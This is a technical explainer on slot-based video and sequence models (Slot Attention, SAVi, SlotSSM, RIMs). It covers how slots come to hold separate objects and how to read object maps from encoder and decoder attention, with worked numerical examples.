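# Object-level structure in slot-based sequence models, and how to read it from decoder attention maps

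## Slots, image decoders and what a slot map is meant to show

A slot-based sequence model is a neural network that reads a sequence, most often a video, and carries its memory forward as a small set of separate vectors called slots. Researchers usually train such a model only to reproduce the frames it receives or to predict the frames that follow. After training, they often find that different slots correspond to different objects or parts of objects. To show this, they usually colour each position in a frame according to the slot that the model's image decoder weights most there. A picture of three balls in three colours may be evidence that the model represents three balls, depending on how the picture was computed from the frame.

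### One state vector or several

To predict the next frame of a video in which three white balls bounce off one another in an empty window, a model needs some record of where each ball is and how fast it is moving. Many sequence models store all of this in one vector and update the whole vector with every new frame. In *Slot State Space Models*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2024) call this a monolithic state and argue that it entangles the motions of objects that mostly move independently. Their model instead keeps several vectors and updates each one largely on its own, with a limited exchange between them to handle collisions.

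A single vector can record the features in a scene without recording which ones belong to the same object, a long-known problem called the superposition catastrophe. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that if the entries record something red, something green, an apple and a pear, they fit a red apple beside a green pear just as well as a green apple beside a red pear. With the balls, the entries might record one ball on the left, one on the right, one rising and one falling, but not which of them is rising. Slots remove the ambiguity by giving each object's features their own vector. In the most general kind, which Greff and colleagues call instance slots, all slots share one format and any slot can hold any object. Because these slots are interchangeable, some mechanism has to route different objects to different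 slots, or the slots may all end up with the same content.

A single vector does not always fail in this way. Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects*, trained models with and without slots on five datasets of moving objects. They changed one object at a time and tested whether a linear classifier could identify that object from the change in the model's state. For a slot-free model trained to predict its own next state, the classifier was right almost every time on the simplest scenes and about 70% of the time on harder ones. That model also matched or beat its slot-based counterpart at prediction, although the same units still carried information about several objects at once.

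Jiang and colleagues found a clear advantage for slots on the bouncing balls. Given 10 frames, their slot model predicted the next 20 with lower error than a single-state model. It also outperformed a version that had the same multi-slot encoder and decoder but an undivided memory between them. These results come from different models and data, and they don't contradict each other. Slots can help prediction, but they are not the only way for a network to represent objects separately. Because the slot vectors are separate from the start, a researcher can examine which of them each part of an image draws on.

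### From a frame to a reconstruction

The encoder, a convolutional or similar image network, turns a frame of the ball video into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small region. The slots then collect information from this grid using attention weights. In the object-discovery version of Jiang and colleagues' model, a frame of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a grid of 4,096 vectors, and 11 slots draw on it. A slot that gives high weight to the positions on the left-hand ball takes most of its new content from there.

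The recurrent core combines what each slot has just collected with what it held after the previous frame. Combining frames can give the slot velocity, since one frame gives only positions. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) describes this cycle as correction and prediction. The model corrects the slots against the current frame, then predicts a starting value for each slot at the next frame, which helps the same slot follow the same ball. The slots also exchange information during the prediction step.

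The decoder turns the slots back into a picture. One common design decodes each slot separately into a full-size image and one extra score per pixel, called an alpha-mixing logit. At each pixel, the decoder converts the slots' logits into weights that add up to one, and the reconstruction is the weighted sum of the slots' images. In the other common design, each position in the output image gathers information from the slots through cross-attention. Newer systems keep the same basic structure. The video model in *SlotDiT* (2026) also carries slots from frame to frame and mixes per-slot outputs with alpha masks, but it mixes feature maps instead of images, and a further network renders the pixels.

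Training compares the result with the real frame. With oₜ for the frame at time t, ôₜ for the reconstruction and T for the number of frames, the loss is

L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ôₜ − oₜ‖²

or, put simply, the squared pixel error averaged over the frames. A model that predicts has a later frame as its target. Nobody outlines a ball, names it or tells the model that there are three. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the attention mechanism on which most of these models build. In their object-discovery experiments on still images they trained on reconstruction error alone, and brought in the true object outlines only afterwards, to score the outcome.

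Researchers still make some choices, such as the number of slots. Locatello and colleagues used seven for scenes with at most six objects. Some published models also get more help. Kipf and colleagues gave several versions of their model hints, such as the centre of each object in the first frame, and rightly call that setting weakly supervised.

### Softmax and cross-attention in numbers

The weights in all of these steps come from a function called softmax. Given a score sₖ for each slot k, it returns

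wₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

so that every weight is positive and the weights sum to one. Adding one to a score multiplies that slot's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7.

Cross-attention adds a rule for computing the scores, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard version. The receiving side supplies a query vector, and each item on the giving side supplies a key and a value vector. The score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its softmax weight.

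Suppose a model has three slots, and one output position, at the edge of a ball, has the query (2, 0, 2, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number representing brightness. Real models learn the queries, keys and values, and use much longer vectors.

| Slot | Key | Dot product | Score | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
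| B | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| C | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The output is about 0.65. Slot A supplies most of it, and a coloured map would show this position in A's colour, although a third of the weight went to the other two slots. In an alpha-mixing decoder, the network produces the scores directly, without queries and keys. If it gave the three slots scores of 2, 1 and 0 at some pixel, the weights would be the same as in the table.

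### The encoder map and the decoder map

A slot-based model therefore has two sets of weights that link slots to places in the image. The encoder map contains the weights used to combine information from image positions into slots. The decoder map contains the weights used to combine information from the slots at each output position, through cross-attention or alpha mixing. The two maps look similar when coloured in, and papers do not always make clear which one they show.

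Encoder and decoder attention run in opposite directions, and their weights can be normalised differently. In the decoder, information flows from slots to positions, and ordinary attention makes each position's weights sum to one across the slots. In the encoder, information flows from positions to slots, and ordinary attention makes each slot's weights sum to one across the positions, independently of the other slots. Many slot models normalise over slots in the encoder too, so a higher weight for one slot at a given position means lower weights for the others. This is called competitive attention. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026), a study of robot imitation learning, has an example of the resulting division. Seven slots shared the 196 patches of a camera view. One slot covered 122 of them, mostly table, while smaller ones covered the cube and the goal marker.

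The two maps need not coincide. A slot's information about a white ball might come from a few positions near the centre, while its decoded mask still covers the whole disc. Similarly, *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) found that the attention weights were often concentrated on small regions within objects, while the alpha masks came close to the full outlines. In *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Moon and Heo (2026) measured the agreement between the two maps in video models with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. An existing model, SlotContrast, scored 73.0, and a training method designed to bring its maps together raised this to 85.7. *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a conflict between how the encoder groups features and what the decoder's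 error signal rewards, which would mean that the remaining gap is not just measurement noise.

Locatello and colleagues drew this distinction at the start of this line of work, noting that their object-discovery scores used masks predicted by the decoder, not the attention maps.

### Three claims from one coloured map

People commonly take a coloured decoder map to support three claims of quite different strength. The weakest is that the decoder draws mainly on one slot in each region. A map is direct evidence of this if the winning weights are large, but weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would give the same colour as a clear win. The pattern is also partly due to the decoder's design. Locatello and colleagues remark that researchers typically choose the decoder so that each slot decodes only a region of the image.

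A stronger claim is that each slot holds information about one object only. The map doesn't establish this, because a decoder can leave much of a slot's contents unused. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested a similar claim on photographs. For each object, they picked the slot whose decoder mask covered it best and used that slot's vector to search for other objects of the same category. When they painted everything outside the object grey, the search kept only 42.5% of its accuracy. Plain averaging of the encoder's features inside the object's outline kept 33.0%, but the slot search had started from a lower accuracy, and the two methods did equally well with the object alone. The pixels outside the object had therefore affected the slot, even when its mask fitted the object well. Part of the loss may come from the grey fill itself, which is an unusual input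 for the network, and the test doesn't show what the slot held about any particular neighbour. Even so, the result is enough to show that a well-fitting mask doesn't guarantee that a slot holds information about its object only. In sequence models, slots also exchange information, which can mix their contents further. This isn't always harmful, since the slot for one ball needs some information about another to predict a collision between them.

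The strongest claim is that the model computes with these slots as objects, for instance that it predicts where a ball will go from that ball's slot and the slots of whatever it hits. Greff and colleagues distinguish between dividing the input into entities, representing those entities separately, and using them to build predictions. A network could do the first without the last. A decoder map shows how the finished slots contribute to an image, but not how the core computed them. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their maps that the object-centric representation lets the model capture dynamics and interactions efficiently. Their prediction results show that a divided memory helped, but not whether dividing it by object was the reason, and the slot-free models of Saanum and colleagues show that good prediction is possible without slots. Settling the question requires changing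 a slot and checking how the prediction changes.

Jiang and colleagues describe the division in their maps as "emergent modularity". "Emergent" here means that the model was trained without targets assigning slots to objects. The architecture still favours some division of the scene, because the designer provides a handful of separate vectors, updates each mostly alone and makes the decoder share out every pixel among them. Which division appears is less certain. Locatello and colleagues write that their mechanism "does not know about objects per-se" and could equally cluster colours or regions of space, depending on the task. In one of five training runs on a dataset of simple block shapes, it cut the images into stripes. Kipf and colleagues add that the notion of an object is ambiguous and depends on the task, so a model may split something that a person would count as one thing.

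Locatello and colleagues proposed inspecting the attention masks to check whether the slots had specialised in unwanted ways, but wrote that more work was needed before attention weights could properly explain a network's predictions, especially where a person cannot interpret the input features. They were referring to encoder masks, so their recommendation does not automatically apply to the decoder maps in later papers. The concern about input features has grown since 2020 because many current models attend to features from large pretrained image networks. Meivar and Avidan found that a feature taken from inside an object's outline already contains information from its surroundings before any slot attends to it.

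## How slots in a sequence model come to hold different objects

A model needs more than several memory vectors, or slots, for each to hold a different object. Locatello and colleagues tested a control model with the same image encoder, slot decoder and reconstruction loss as their main model, but with a plain feed-forward network that filled all the slots at once from the image features. On rendered scenes with up to six simple objects, the control model's masks scored 60.4 on the adjusted Rand index, against 98.8 for the model with their attention mechanism. So separate slots and a suitable decoder produce part of the division into objects, and much of the rest comes from how the slots collect information. The control model also filled its slots in a fixed order, with different weights for each, and Locatello and colleagues attribute its poor score to that order. Their attention mechanism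 makes slots compete for the image and applies the same operations to every slot. Later sequence models keep or drop these two features in different combinations.

### One round of Slot Attention

Slot Attention takes a set of feature vectors xᵢ, one for each image patch, and uses them to fill K slots sₖ. Each slot starts as a random draw from the same Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns in training. The starting vectors must differ because all slots go through the same operations with the same weights. Two slots that started with the same vector would receive the same information in every round and stay identical.

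Learned linear maps turn each slot into a query and each patch into a key and a value, which give the usual cross-attention scores:

Mᵢₖ = key(xᵢ) · query(sₖ) / √D

where D is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax runs over the slots at each patch:

aᵢₖ = exp(Mᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Mᵢⱼ)

This is the step in which the slots compete. Each slot then takes an average of the patches' values, after rescaling its own weights so that they add up to one over the patches:

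uₖ = Σᵢ aᵢₖ value(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢₖ

Without the division, a slot that covers a hundred patches would receive an update roughly a hundred times as large as the update to a slot that covers one. Locatello and colleagues report that averaging instead of summing made the mechanism more stable.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small learned network, combines this average with the slot's old content. For each entry in the vector, it computes how much of the old value to replace. All slots share the same GRU. The updated slots give new queries, and the model repeats the round with the same weights, three times in these experiments.

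Suppose a frame has four patches, three on a large ball and one on a small ball. Each large-ball patch has features (2, 0), and the small-ball patch has features (0, 2). Slot A starts at (1.5, 0) and slot B at (1, 0.5), so both resemble the large ball more than the small one. To keep the arithmetic short, we set the queries, keys and values equal to the vectors themselves and omit the division by √D.

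| Patch | Score A | Score B | Weight A | Weight B | Share of A's average | Share of B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ball (each of three) | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Small ball | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

After one round, slot A's average is (1.78, 0.22) and slot B's is (1.05, 0.95). B still mixes the two balls, with about 52% of its average coming from the large one. If the GRU replaces the old content completely each round, A's weight on the large-ball patches and B's weight on the small-ball patch both rise to 0.81 in the second round and 0.89 in the third. The large ball's share of B's content falls to 41% and then to 27%. Trained models behave similarly. Locatello and colleagues found that first-round attention weights still put parts of several objects into one slot, but that the slots had specialised by the second round.

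Slot Attention is close to soft k-means, a clustering method that assigns each data point partly to each centre, moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Slot Attention replaces the distance between points and centres with a learned similarity, and the plain average with a learned update. Clusters match objects only if the learned keys are alike within an object and different between objects, which depends on the image features and on training.

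### Normalising over slots or over inputs

If the example used ordinary attention, with the softmax over the patches, the large ball would supply 98% of slot A's average and 89% of slot B's. After a second round, slot B's figure would rise to about 99%. Both slots would hold the large ball, and the representation would contain almost nothing about the small one.

The two methods differ only in that the competitive weight divides exp(Mᵢₖ) by a total for the patch, which is large when another slot matches the patch well. A patch that matches slot A well therefore counts for less in slot B's average. Competition also forces every patch to be assigned to some slot, whereas ordinary attention can give a patch almost no weight in any slot.

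The example understates what ordinary attention can do, because the two slots began with similar queries and no training took place. A model can learn a separate starting query for each slot, and a reconstruction loss penalises it if the small ball is missing from the output, so training can move the queries apart. With ordinary attention, the model has to learn this separation from the loss, whereas competition between slots encourages it by design.

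There is good evidence that competition between slots matters more to Slot Attention's success than the GRU or its other special parts. In *Inverted-Attention Transformers Can Learn Object Representations*, Wu, Greff and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest set of changes that would bring a standard Transformer, a network made of stacked attention layers, up to the level of specialised slot models. They compared several intermediate designs on seven image and video datasets. Inverting the attention alone, so that the softmax runs over slots, gave performance competitive with the best Slot Attention models in several domains, though the GRU and other parts may still have helped on some datasets. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2022), in *Towards Self-Supervised Learning of Global and Object-Centric Representations*, also found competition important for discovering objects in CLEVR, a dataset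 of rendered geometric shapes.

The case for repeated rounds is weaker. Locatello and colleagues trained with three rounds and found that running more at test time improved the division further, especially in scenes with more objects than the training images had. But *Simplified priors for Object-Centric Learning* (2024) describes a model without repetition that combines ordinary convolution and pooling layers with a simplified slot-attention layer. The model matched or outperformed other object-centric methods on standard tests. Repetition may mostly compensate for starting vectors that contain nothing about the image. Zhao, Yang and colleagues similarly argue in *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) that such "cold-start" queries lack cues about the particular image and so make the grouping less precise. In a video, this problem is worst on the first frame, because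 later frames can start from slots that already have content.

### Passing slots from frame to frame

SAVi (Slot Attention for Video), the video model of Kipf and colleagues, starts each frame from the slots of the previous frame. Suppose slot 2 held a ball. If the ball still looks much the same and has not moved far, slot 2's query will match the ball's patches in the new frame better than the other slots' queries do, so slot 2 takes those patches again. A model that ran Slot Attention afresh on every frame would draw new random slots each time, so the ball might be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next.

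With Sₜ for the slots that enter frame t, the cycle of correction and prediction is

Ŝₜ = SlotAttention(features of frame t, starting from Sₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = Predictor(Ŝₜ)

The predictor is a Transformer layer in which the slots attend to one another, followed by a small network that processes each slot alone. It can move a slot's estimate of its ball forward along the ball's path and adjust two slots together when their balls are about to collide. The decoder reads Ŝₜ, not Sₜ₊₁, so its map for frame t shows slots that have already taken information from that frame. SAVi needs fewer rounds per frame than the image model because most slots start close to their final values. It uses two rounds in the fully unsupervised experiments and one in the others.

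Kipf and colleagues compared SAVi with Slot Attention applied to each frame separately on CATER, a dataset of synthetic videos of simple 3D objects. On the adjusted Rand index for foreground objects, Slot Attention scored 7.3 and SAVi scored 92.8 without any hints about the objects. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in consistency over time, because the score treats all of an object's pixels in the whole video as one group. A model could divide every frame perfectly and still score badly if its slots swapped objects between frames. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) describes SAVi as a standard object-centric encoder and, for its experiments with videos of colliding objects, trains a version with seven slots and two rounds per frame.

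Unlike in a still image, a slot carried forward from an earlier frame may represent an object that is now hidden. Suppose one ball passes behind another. The hidden ball's slot now matches nothing in the frame and gets a weight of only 0.05 at each of four patches, while the visible ball's slot gets 0.95. The averaging step divides each slot's weights by their sum, so both slots end up with a weight of 0.25 per patch. Both then receive the same average, which contains no record of how weak the hidden ball's match was. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one reason why slots lose their objects when something blocks the view.

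To address this, they multiply each rescaled weight by the square root of the original competitive weight, without rescaling again. In the example, the weight for the hidden ball's slot would drop to about 0.06 per patch, while the other slot's would stay at 0.24. They also split each slot into a part for the object's current appearance and a part for its lasting identity, because reconstruction rewards a slot for following every change in appearance, while tracking requires the slot to stay the same. The two changes together beat earlier methods on the same foreground score, by 3.7 points on a synthetic video dataset and by 9.7 on YouTube videos.

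### Recurrent modules before Slot Attention

Dividing a recurrent memory into parts that mostly work alone predates Slot Attention. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) divided a recurrent network into modules (RIMs), each with its own state vector and weights. Their reason, which Jiang and colleagues later gave for slots, was that objects mostly move independently.

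At every time step, each RIM attends to the input, which includes an extra "null" element made of zeros. The model activates a fixed number of RIMs, those that give the null element the least weight. Each active RIM updates its state with its own recurrent network, then reads from the other RIMs through attention. Inactive RIMs keep their states unchanged. RIMs therefore compete to update, whereas in Slot Attention every slot updates and the slots compete for individual patches. For images, Goyal and colleagues also describe a variant in which RIMs compete at each position, which is closer to what slot models do now.

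In one test, models trained on videos of four bouncing balls were given 15 real frames of a video with six to eight balls and had to predict the next 35. Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs) predicted the motion better than an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with a single state, and doubling the LSTM's state from 256 to 512 units hardly changed the gap. Because the number of balls changed, this is a reasonable test of whether a divided memory copes better with new combinations, but prediction error cannot show which RIM held which ball.

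When each module has its own weights, the number of parameters grows with the number of modules, and a module whose weights suit one kind of motion may handle others badly. It is also less clear that any module can hold any object. Jiang and colleagues built a related recurrent network in which all slots share weights and every slot updates at every step, and found that it trained more stably and performed better than RIMs. Because the network differs from RIMs in both respects, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, but they consider separate weights the likely cause of RIMs' less stable training and worse performance.

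### The SlotSSM recurrence

SAVi has to finish one frame before it can begin the next, because the finished slots provide the next frame's queries. Jiang and colleagues wanted separate slots in a memory that could train on all frames in parallel, and built theirs, called SlotSSM, from a state space model (SSM). An SSM updates its memory hₜ from an input eₜ, and produces an output yₜ, by matrix multiplication:

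hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜeₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

The transition matrix Aₜ sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps and how the memory's entries combine. The input matrix Bₜ sets what enters the memory, and the output matrix Cₜ sets what the layer reads from it. In recent SSMs, including the Mamba design that Jiang and colleagues use, learned functions compute these matrices from the current input. Because the matrices do not depend on the previous memory, a layer can process a whole video in parallel.

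SlotSSM treats eₜ, hₜ and yₜ as K slots placed end to end, and makes all three matrices block-diagonal. Such a matrix has one square or rectangular block per slot along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The large equation then falls apart into K small ones, with sₜᵏ for the input to slot k:

hₜᵏ = A(sₜᵏ)hₜ₋₁ᵏ + B(sₜᵏ)sₜᵏ

yₜᵏ = C(sₜᵏ)hₜᵏ

Many ordinary SSMs already have a diagonal Aₜ, but they mix the entries of the memory elsewhere, such as in the layers between SSMs. In SlotSSM, block k of each matrix depends only on slot k's input, so the recurrence passes no information between slots. All slots share the functions A, B and C, but their matrices can differ at a given moment because their inputs differ.

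Take two slots whose memories are single numbers, 0.8 for slot 1 and 0.2 for slot 2. Their new inputs are 1.0 and 0.6. Say that the shared functions turn the first input into A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, and the second into A = 0.5 and B = 0.5. Then

slot 1: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.82

slot 2: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40

Slot 1 mostly keeps its old content, while slot 2 takes in more of the new frame. Slot 1's value is 0.82 regardless of what slot 2 receives. A full matrix would not keep slot 1 independent of slot 2 in this way. For example, if the zero linking slot 2's old memory to slot 1 were 0.3 instead, slot 1's value would be 0.88, and part of that value would come from slot 2's old memory.

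Exchange between slots comes after each recurrence, when a component called the slot mixer lets every slot's output attend to all the outputs, adds the result to the slot's own output, and then processes each slot alone with a small shared network. Let C = 1, so that the outputs are 0.82 and 0.40, and suppose that slot 1 gives a weight of 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to slot 2. Leaving out the learned maps, its mixed output is

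0.82 + (0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.40) ≈ 1.54

of which 0.10 comes from slot 2. Mixed outputs do not flow back into the memory that produced them, but they are the input to the next layer, and that layer has a memory of its own. From the second layer on, then, a slot's memory can contain information about objects in other slots. Block-diagonal matrices keep the recurrence separate within each layer, which is a weaker property than keeping each slot free of everything but its own object.

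### Plain SlotSSM and OC-SlotSSM

Jiang and colleagues describe two versions of the model, and only one of them uses competitive attention.

| | SlotSSM | OC-SlotSSM |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax in the encoder | Over image positions, for each slot | Over slots, for each image position |
| Where slots read the frame | At the first layer | At every layer |
| Starting queries | One learned vector per slot | One learned vector per slot |
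| Later queries to the frame | None | The slots from the layer before |
| Number of slots | Can differ between layers | Same in all layers |

In plain SlotSSM, the division of objects among slots has to come from the learned queries, self-attention among them in the encoder, and the separate memories. Self-attention adjusts each query based on the others before it reads from the image, so it can partly substitute for competition. OC-SlotSSM (object-centric SlotSSM) adds direct competition between slots for each position. Because every layer reads the same frame again with updated queries, the stack of layers also serves the same role as the repeated rounds in Slot Attention.

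Unlike SAVi, which passes its slots from one frame to the next, OC-SlotSSM starts its first layer from the same learned queries at every frame, so the first encoder map depends only on the current frame. Information from earlier frames enters through each layer's memory and can influence attention from the second layer on. The model could not be trained in parallel if each frame's queries depended on the previous frame's finished slots. OC-SlotSSM locates hidden objects in long videos better than the plain version, but the two differ in several respects, so the gain can't be attributed to competition alone.

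Learned queries also change what a slot's number means. In Slot Attention with random starting vectors, the slots are exchangeable, so swapping two slots' starting vectors only swaps their final contents, and "slot 3" has no meaning beyond a single run. With learned queries, slot 3 starts from the same vector in every video, and training can make it tend to take the background or whatever is in the lower left. It need not hold the same object each time, because the result still depends on the frame. If slot 3 is always red in a set of coloured maps, and red always marks the lower left, the slot may be following a place rather than an object. SAVi allows either kind of start, so the model's name isn't enough to tell which kind a map shows.

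The choice also affects how well a model handles crowded scenes. Randomly drawn slots come from one distribution, so a user can draw more of them after training, whereas a model that learns a separate vector for each slot has no vector for an extra one. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven randomly drawn slots, and it still divided scenes of up to ten objects well when they gave it eleven slots.

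### When every token contains every source

Competition divides an image's patches among the slots, which works for opaque objects because most patches show only one object. But when two people speak at once, their voices add together, and every short stretch of the recording contains both. Suppose that each token, the counterpart of a patch, contains ten parts of a loud source to one part of a quiet source. Every slot's average will have that same ratio however the tokens are divided, so slots can receive quite different tokens and still hold the same source.

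In *When Attention Collapses*, Houba (2026) argues that, during training, the loud source dominates the keys of all tokens and therefore the error signal that adjusts each slot's query, so the queries all move in much the same direction. Houba calls the outcome "slot collapse". Other papers use that phrase when one slot represents the whole scene, so "redundant slots" is a clearer name for several slots that follow one source.

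Houba's remedy is to keep track of what earlier slots have already explained. Each token i has an evidence value eᵢ, which starts at 1. The slots run one after another, and each uses a softmax over tokens:

αₖᵢ = softmax over i of (scoreₖᵢ + γ log eᵢ)

After slot k has attended, the model reduces the evidence at every token:

eᵢ ← eᵢ(1 − αₖᵢ)

The model also scales each token's features by its evidence before computing keys and values. If the first slot gives a token a weight of 0.6, the token's evidence falls to 0.4. With γ = 3, the added term alone multiplies the token's relative weight for the next slot by 0.4³, or about 0.06, which shifts that slot's attention toward other tokens.

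To test this, Houba generated signals of 256 samples from one to four sources plus noise, with one source five to ten times as strong as the others. The signals were sine waves, bell-shaped bumps, or sine waves inside bell-shaped envelopes. The models had 16 tokens and five slots, and each was trained on 5,000 signals with five random seeds. They learned to predict the true properties of each source, such as its frequency, whereas the video models learned to reconstruct their input. The overlap score is the share of signals, among those with at least two sources, in which two slots put their highest weight on the same token. Houba then repeated the comparison on real audio, using four-second mixtures of up to four everyday sounds from the public FUSS collection.

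| Attention | Sine waves | Bumps | Enveloped waves | Real audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| One slot at a time, no tracking | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| One slot at a time, with tracking | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Running the slots one after another gave much worse results unless the model also tracked the evidence. Without tracking, the softmax over tokens allows a slot to select the same tokens as earlier slots, as happened with the large ball under ordinary attention. The form of tracking also matters, since a rule that reduces the evidence less, multiplying it by 1 − α², brought no improvement on real audio, where the overlap was 0.31.

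Houba concludes that adding penalties to the training loss cannot solve the problem. The results support this for slots that run one at a time, where overlap stayed at 0.30 or higher. The evidence is less clear for standard Slot Attention, where penalties on similar slots and similar attention weights, used together, cut the overlap to 0.06, 0.11 and 0.06 on the three synthetic tasks. On sine waves, this is as good as tracking.

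The overlap score also favours tracking by construction, because the method pushes slots away from tokens that other slots have used. Separate peaks also do not prove that the slots hold separate sources if different tokens can contain the same source. A third experiment is more convincing because it also measured how well the model recovered each source. Houba simulated data from LISA, a planned space observatory for gravitational waves, in which the signals of many double stars overlap. Three models differed only in their attention. Overlap, measured here as the similarity between slots' attention weights, fell from 0.99 with standard Slot Attention to 0.67 with slots in turn and 0.08 with tracking. The error in the predicted frequency of each source fell from 0.34 to 0.14 and then 0.05. A guess made without the data has an error of about 0.17.

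## Reading a slot map from the decoder

Every decoder map starts as a table of weights, with one row for each output position and one column for each slot. The slot with the largest weight in each row sets that position's colour. Decoders differ in how they produce this table and in how much of the information going from the slots to the image passes through it.

### Alpha-mixing decoders

A spatial broadcast decoder handles one slot at a time. It copies the slot's vector to every cell of a grid, adds a code for each cell's position, and runs a small network over the grid. In OC-SlotSSM, the network produces four numbers per pixel, three for colour and one for the alpha-mixing logit. With cₖᵢ for the colour that slot k gives pixel i, and αₖᵢ for its logit, the weights and the final colour are

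wₖᵢ = exp(αₖᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼᵢ)

ôᵢ = Σₖ wₖᵢ cₖᵢ

Jiang and colleagues take the argmax over the logits rather than the weights, but this produces the same map. At a given pixel, all slot weights have the same denominator, and the exponential function is increasing, so the slot with the largest logit also has the largest weight.

Raw logits are comparable only between slots at the same pixel. Logits of (3, 1, −1) and (103, 101, 99) both give weights of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), so a heat map of one slot's raw logits can vary strongly across an image even when the slot's weight hardly changes. Comparisons between pixels should use the weights.

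The same design works when the model reconstructs features instead of colours. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, an image model that reconstructs the output of a pretrained network. One version of its decoder gives each slot a feature vector and an alpha value at every image patch. *Slot-BERT* (2025) uses this kind of decoder on surgical video and takes the alpha masks directly as its object segmentation.

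*Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2021) criticises alpha mixing because the decoder computes each slot's contribution to a pixel independently of other slots and pixels, which gives poor images when someone combines slots from different scenes. The same independence helps when reading a map, because slots interact only through the softmax and the weighted sum, and the weights therefore describe all of the mixing at that pixel.

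### Transformer decoders

For the bouncing balls, Jiang and colleagues used a Transformer decoder instead. Each output position starts as a learned code pᵢ that says where it is. The position then passes through three layers, and in each it exchanges information with the other positions through self-attention, gathers information from the slots through cross-attention, and goes through a small network of its own. The cross-attention weights follow the usual formula, with positions supplying the queries and slots the keys:

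Aᵢₖ = softmax over k of (query(pᵢ) · key(sₖ) / √D)

From the second layer on, pᵢ also contains whatever the position has gathered so far. To make a map from these weights:

1. Run the trained model on a frame and save the table A from each layer and each attention head.
2. Choose a layer, and either choose a head or average the heads.
3. Arrange each slot's weights into rows and columns, in the order in which the decoder numbers its positions, and enlarge them to the size of the frame.
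4. Label each pixel with its highest-weighted slot.
5. Give each slot one colour and keep it for the whole video, so that an object that moves to another slot changes colour.

The second step leaves the most room for choice. A Transformer layer usually has several heads, each with its own attention weights. *SPOT* (Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues, 2023) averages the heads of the final layer. Averaging is reasonable, but the slot with the highest average weight can be one that doesn't have the highest weight in any single head. Suppose one head gives three slots the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0) and another gives them (0, 0.4, 0.6). The average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so the map shows the second slot's colour.

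The slot map also depends on whether one averages weights or scores across heads. For example, if two slots have scores of (10, 0) in one head and (0, 2) in each of two others, the average score is higher for the first slot (about 3.3 versus 1.3), but the average weight is higher for the second (about 0.59 versus 0.41).

The Transformer version of DINOSAUR takes its slot maps from the last of four decoder blocks. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports that this block performed better than earlier blocks or an average over all of them. This choice is sensible for segmenting images but gives weaker evidence about the model, because picking the layer whose map best matches the true objects makes the decoder look more object-centred than a map from a typical layer would. Jiang and colleagues do not specify which of the three layers their maps come from or how they treated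 the attention heads, so another researcher could run the same model and get different maps.

Enlarging the map has a similar effect to averaging heads. DINOSAUR divides a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel patches, which gives a 14 by 14 map. It enlarges this map by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of neighbouring values, before taking the argmax. If the two sets of weights above belonged to neighbouring patches instead of heads, the point halfway between them would have weights of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). A thin seam in the second slot's colour would appear between two regions assigned to other slots. Taking the argmax first avoids the seam but leaves blocky edges.

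### Autoregressive decoders

SLATE, the model that Singh, Deng and Ahn proposed, first turns the image into a grid of discrete tokens, one per patch. A Transformer then predicts the tokens in order from the top left, row by row. Its prediction for position i uses the tokens z before it and all K slots:

oᵢ = Transformer(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁; s₁, …, s_K)

The attention maps in the SLATE paper come from the last round of Slot Attention in the encoder, not from this decoder. Singh, Wu and Ahn (2022) extended the design to video as STEVE in *Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos*. They write that models with a Transformer decoder do not provide decoding masks, and they also use the encoder's masks. Jia, Liu and Huang (2022) use encoder masks for the Transformer version of their model in *Improving Object-Centric Learning with Query Optimization*. A caption that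 says only "attention map" can therefore refer to an encoder map, even if the model's decoder has cross-attention.

Such models still provide a decoder map, which both DINOSAUR and SPOT read from the cross-attention of the last block. Each row of weights belongs to the patch that the decoder is about to predict. Assigning each row to the patch that the decoder has just received shifts the whole map by one patch.

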